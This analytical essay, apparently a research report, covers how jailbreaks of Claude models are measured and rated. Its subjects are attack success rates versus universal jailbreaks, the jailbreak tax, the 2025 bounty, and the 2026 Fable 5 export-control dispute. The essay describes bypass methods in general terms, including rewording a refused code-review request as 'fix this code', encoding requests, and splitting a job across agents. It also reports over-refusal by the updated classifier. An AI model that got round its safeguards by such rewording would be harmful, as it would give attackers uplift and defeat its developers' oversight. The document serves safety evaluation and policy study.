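The prompts probably explain most of the gap. The helpful-only model's 16% on the bounty sample is roughly the most that any version of Claude could have scored, and the safety-trained model's 14% is about 88% of that maximum. In the synthetic test, the filter raised the maximum to nearly 100%, and the safety-trained model scored 86%. In both tests, safety training alone stopped only about one in seven or eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked. Dividing the 0.5% rate with both classifiers by the same 16% gives about 3%, fairly close to the synthetic test's 4.4%. These comparisons are rough because the percentages are rounded and the systems differed, but they suggest that the two tests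 mostly agree.

### How much worse are jailbroken answers?

One reason to count detail is that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying their 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

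Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage more precisely. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers against the known solutions. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions it answers. One attack that repeatedly rephrases the question reduced a model's maths accuracy by up to 92%, while others caused almost no loss. The tax had no clear connection with how often an attack got past the refusals, so a success rate based on non-refusals does not indicate how much accuracy is lost.

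Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4. One cut its GPQA Diamond score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. The model lost 56% of its accuracy under the first attack and 34% under the second, or about 85% and 51% of its accuracy above guessing. Both attacks got the model to answer, so a grader that looks only for refusals would treat them as equally good. This supports grading answers on how much detail they contain. But the second attack still left the model with about half of its accuracy above guessing.

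Attackers have since found jailbreaks that reduce a model's accuracy less. In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On a separate set of 25 harmful biology prompts, the same attack got past the deployed classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

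Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was no smaller in larger models. The disagreement may come from the choice of attacks. Most of the jailbreaks in the newer study encoded the request, and more capable models are better at decoding it. The most damaging attack in the older study rewrote the question, which can lose information that no model can recover.

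Zhu and colleagues may also understate how much jailbreaks would degrade a model's answers for a novice. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the most accurate, which an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't do. Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task rather than answer multiple-choice questions, some of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. Still, they recommend that developers no longer count on jailbreaks making a model much worse. Anthropic's earlier trial, in which a jailbroken model gave novices no detectable advantage over internet search, may be a poor guide to newer models.

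### What each measure misses

An attack success rate overstates the danger when it counts vague answers. A better grader can largely fix that, but not the problem of isolated answers. In the invented example, the 40% rate combines answers from four strategies, and someone who knows only strategy D has two of the ten answers they need.

A success rate can also make a system look safer than it is. Nine reports contained half-detail answers to more than six of the ten questions, even though the success rate in the bounty sample was only 0.5%. The rate is low because people try many things that fail before they find something that works. They can then keep using it, so the average over all their attempts is a poor measure of what they can do next.

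Counting universal jailbreaks deals with this by looking at the best method instead of the average one. It is also less sensitive to random grading errors. A grader that wrongly passes 20% of bad answers adds up to 20 percentage points to a success rate, but if its mistakes were independent it would pass ten bad answers in a row only about once in ten million times. (Mistakes are not independent when participants learn to exploit the grader, as they did in the bounty.)

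The count's weakness is that it ignores partial successes. In the invented example, it is zero even if the attacker can get all ten answers by switching between methods. If a developer improved the filters so that the best method answered three questions instead of six, the count would not change.

For the long projects Anthropic had in mind, how many harmful questions the best jailbreak works on is more relevant than the average success rate over all attempts. An attack success rate is more useful for comparing versions of a filter on a fixed set of attacks, where small differences matter and the number of universal jailbreaks would probably be zero for every version.

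Researchers can report both measures if they publish their results in enough detail. Sharma and colleagues provided some of this detail by showing how many questions each report answered and how many reports answered each question. To work out how far an attacker could get with two or three of the jailbreaks, readers would also need to know which questions each report answered.

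## How have outsiders judged the definition?

In 2025, critics objected that Anthropic's definition gave too little weight to narrow jailbreaks. In June 2026, the US government restricted a new Claude model over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow, and about 100 security professionals signed a letter opposing the decision. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that includes universality as one of four factors.

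### Reactions in 2025

On 3 February 2025, the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection.

That May, Anthropic said the measures don't aim to stop narrow jailbreaks. That makes sense for a novice who needs dozens of answers, but less so for an attacker who can collect several narrow jailbreaks, as the first person to pass all eight levels of the demo did. The "high-risk vulnerability" category that Cunningham and colleagues added in 2026 partly addresses Willison's objection.

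Willison also gave the demo's first question, about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, to DeepSeek's R1 model, which answered it. He didn't grade the answer or draw a conclusion from it. But if another public chatbot answers a question well, getting the same answer from Claude provides little uplift, so the question is a weak test of whether the filters prevent uplift.

A second objection is that it's unclear what counts as one jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release, discussed the demo in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). One of the hosts said that requiring the same jailbreak on all eight levels had felt like moving the goalposts. Pliny asked what "one jailbreak" even means when the questions change and the attack takes several turns.

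Anthropic didn't change the requirement partway through the challenge. VentureBeat reported on the first day that participants had to beat all eight levels with one jailbreak. Pliny's question is harder to answer, and Anthropic faced it a week later, when it had to decide which of the four full passes had used a universal jailbreak.

At least one competitor found the definition useful. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for ChatGPT agent also reserved its top prize for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions.

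Pliny's other complaints were about the contest. He had passed roughly four levels with a modified version of an old prompt when the interface stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted the same answer and kept advancing until he reached the final message. After he posted a video of this, Anthropic fixed the bug, checked its servers and said that nobody had won yet. VentureBeat likewise reported that nobody had broken the model "based on Anthropic's definition". The definition hardly matters here, because people who advanced through the bug hadn't got the model to answer the later questions.

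After the fix, Pliny had to restart from the first level, and he saw no reason to do that for free. He asked Anthropic to publish the data it was collecting from volunteers. Anthropic added cash prizes but, by his account, never released the data, so he did not resume.

Pliny also said the automated grader made many mistakes, both passing answers it should have failed and failing answers it should have passed. Anthropic later checked and found few errors overall but many more on the fourth question, around where Pliny got stuck, so his impression may have been fair for the part of the contest he saw.

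The missing data matters more than the bug because, without the winning conversations, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic correctly distinguished one jailbreak from several, or how useful the answers were. But publishing the conversations in full would give everyone working attacks along with the answers, so Anthropic had a good reason to withhold at least the successful ones.

The impression readers got from news coverage of the result depended on which count they noticed. The Decoder opened its update by saying that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" within six days, then quoted Jan Leike's caveat that there was still no universal jailbreak. Both statements were fair at the time. Anthropic's final count of one universal jailbreak is also accurate, but it leaves out three other full passes.

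In the same interview, Pliny said that an attacker can split a harmful job into pieces that each look innocent and give them to separate AI agents. The 2025 tests didn't cover this. Anthropic's ten questions were all about weapons, so a filter had a recognizable subject to detect. In cybersecurity, much of an attacker's work looks the same as a defender's, and the next dispute was about this similarity.

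### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected organizations for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The low-end estimate for the 2025 bounty was over 3,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organizations hadn't found a universal jailbreak on long tasks either, though the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test.

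It's hard to tell how close the institute came, because Anthropic had loosened the definition. In 2025, a method had to work on every question in a fixed list. For Fable, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Neither post gives a number of tasks.

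Soon after the launch, Pliny announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots and said he had used several AI agents to extract information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said he had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

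If those facts are right, Pliny's examples gave attackers very little help. But Anthropic was also using a narrower meaning of "jailbreak" than before. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to provide meaningful help with high-risk activities, whereas the 2025 paper counted a method that got a single forbidden answer as a jailbreak, though not a universal one. Three weeks after the SecurityWeek statement, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) returned to the broader meaning and described the jailbreaks reported so far as "minor".

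The security expert Bruce Schneier also used the broad meaning. In his two-sentence post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. He didn't discuss how much the bypass let anyone do, which was the point in dispute.

### The Amazon report

The jailbreak that led to government action came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

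On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has set up bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), she writes that the researchers took code containing known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they then asked it to fix the code, it did. In several more steps, some manual, they turned the results into scripts for testing the fixes.

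Moussouris argues that this "is not a guardrail bypass" because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws in just this way. That seems too strong, because Fable had refused to review the code and then did much the same work when the request was reworded, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for targets.

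Her argument is stronger as a claim about uplift, and Anthropic later published tests that support it. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that as well, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. (Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only the finding of flaws.)

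Anthropic chose Moussouris and ran these tests itself, so neither she nor the tests are fully independent. She said she wasn't paid, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticizing. The open letter adds some support. Its signatories, including people from Google and Nvidia, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". But most of them hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what Amazon found.

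Willison (2026), in a post about Moussouris's article, agreed that the decision was absurd, since security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. He worried that officials without technical knowledge would now ban any model that helps people secure their code. This is consistent with his 2025 complaint, because a narrow jailbreak can reveal a gap in the safeguards without being a good reason to withdraw the model.

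Schneier also opposed the controls, but for a different reason. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harm, and that restricting one model can only delay misuse briefly. He expected other leading companies to catch up within months and open models within a year. He also thinks that much of a model's hacking ability depends on the software around it, which lets cheaper models do similar work. If he is right, even a universal jailbreak of Fable would give attackers only a temporary advantage.

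### The government's reasons

The government has published little of its reasoning. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from all countries. It also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export.

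White House adviser David Sacks said on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the export controls when Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying the company never refused to fix anything and hadn't received any details.

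A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official also said the administration didn't consider other companies' models a threat because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. This suggests that officials were less concerned about what Amazon had got out of Fable than about what else the filters were blocking. If a simple change of wording gets past the filters once, a better attacker might find one that gets more dangerous material.

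That worry is reasonable, and calling a jailbreak "non-universal" doesn't fully answer it, because the first sign of a serious weakness may well be narrow. But Anthropic says Amazon's method hadn't reached any ability that only Mythos had, and the government hasn't published evidence that it did.

Other concerns may have played a part. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials feared China had gained access to Mythos, which testing Fable's filters could not resolve. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision.

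The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she calls the result "friendly fire". She notes that Anthropic had judged its 2025 prototype impractical partly because it refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic had argued that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model, but restoring the model involved fixing the jailbreak anyway.

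### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Its post of 30 June distinguished three kinds. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

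Anthropic then published a more detailed draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
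| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

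Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and attackers can find it without the model.

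The Amazon jailbreak would probably also be rated CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. It was easy to use and, after the news coverage, easy to discover, but neither fact would change the rating. The rule therefore supports the position Anthropic took in June, which is a reason to examine the rule closely.

A jailbreak's score depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. Anthropic counts its own earlier models among the tools attackers already have, so each release lowers the score of later jailbreaks. This correctly measures what one jailbreak adds, but it could hide a gradual rise in what everyone can do. Schneier's point about software also complicates the comparison, because a weaker model may match Fable only after someone has built the right tools around it, and the draft doesn't specify whether that model should count as an existing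 alternative.

The biggest change from the 2025 definition is that a jailbreak no longer has to be universal to be serious. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak, even a narrow or unreliable one, revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if there is no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others to do more damage. The last reason partly answers Willison's old objection, since two narrow jailbreaks can matter more together than either does alone.

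The new scale keeps some of the 2025 reasoning. Breadth still matters partly because an attack may have several steps, and a jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if an expert has to sort its good answers from its bad ones. But the 2025 definition focused on a novice who needs the model to supply missing expertise, while the new scale gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. There are already many skilled hackers, and one of them may need help with only a single difficult step.

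The scale also makes severity depend on who knows about a jailbreak, which doesn't affect whether a jailbreak is universal in the 2025 sense. A method that a trusted tester keeps secret gets zero for discoverability, and its score rises if it leaks. This is useful for deciding how fast to respond, as Anthropic intends, but it makes the scores less suitable for comparing how well two sets of filters work.
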